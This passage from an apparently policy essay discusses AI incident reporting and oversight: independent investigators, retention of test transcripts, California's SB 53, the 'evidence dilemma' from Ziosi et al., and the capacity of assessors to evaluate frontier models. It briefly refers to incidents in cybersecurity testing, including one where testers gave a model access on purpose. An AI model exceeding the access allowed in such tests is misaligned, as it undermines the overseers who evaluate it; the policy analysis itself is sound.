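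Companies can also hide failures, as Cruise did, or not notice them. Independent investigation is the best answer to both problems. An investigator with METR's access and the NTSB's legal authority could examine incidents the company had overlooked or chosen not to disclose, but it would still need records. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it had kept them, so requiring companies to keep records of tests may matter as much as requiring them to report incidents.

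The last objection is that lawmakers will write rules to fit the latest event. Keeping cybersecurity tests off the internet would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it would not address the case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, where testers gave the model access on purpose. Coglianese's point about learning from disasters also applies here.

### Writing the draft first

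Drafting standards before an incident reduces this last problem, because drafters can consider a whole class of failures without pressure for a quick answer. It also makes incidents more useful, since the crashes rarely started work on a standard but could affect one already in progress.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) takes a middle position. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way out because the law has companies produce evidence about risks before governments decide on stricter rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the approach works only if the reports cover the incidents that matter, and the law's first major test fell outside its threshold. The paper lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California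 still has to secure.

SB 53 also provides a way for future standards to influence developers. It requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices into its safety framework, according to the law firm Sidley Austin. California similarly has automated vehicle companies describe the standards they followed in their safety case. A company could still choose a weak standard or explain why it used none.

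Someone would also have to check the companies' work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a proposed requirement to assess frontier models would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. The proposal relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to examine.
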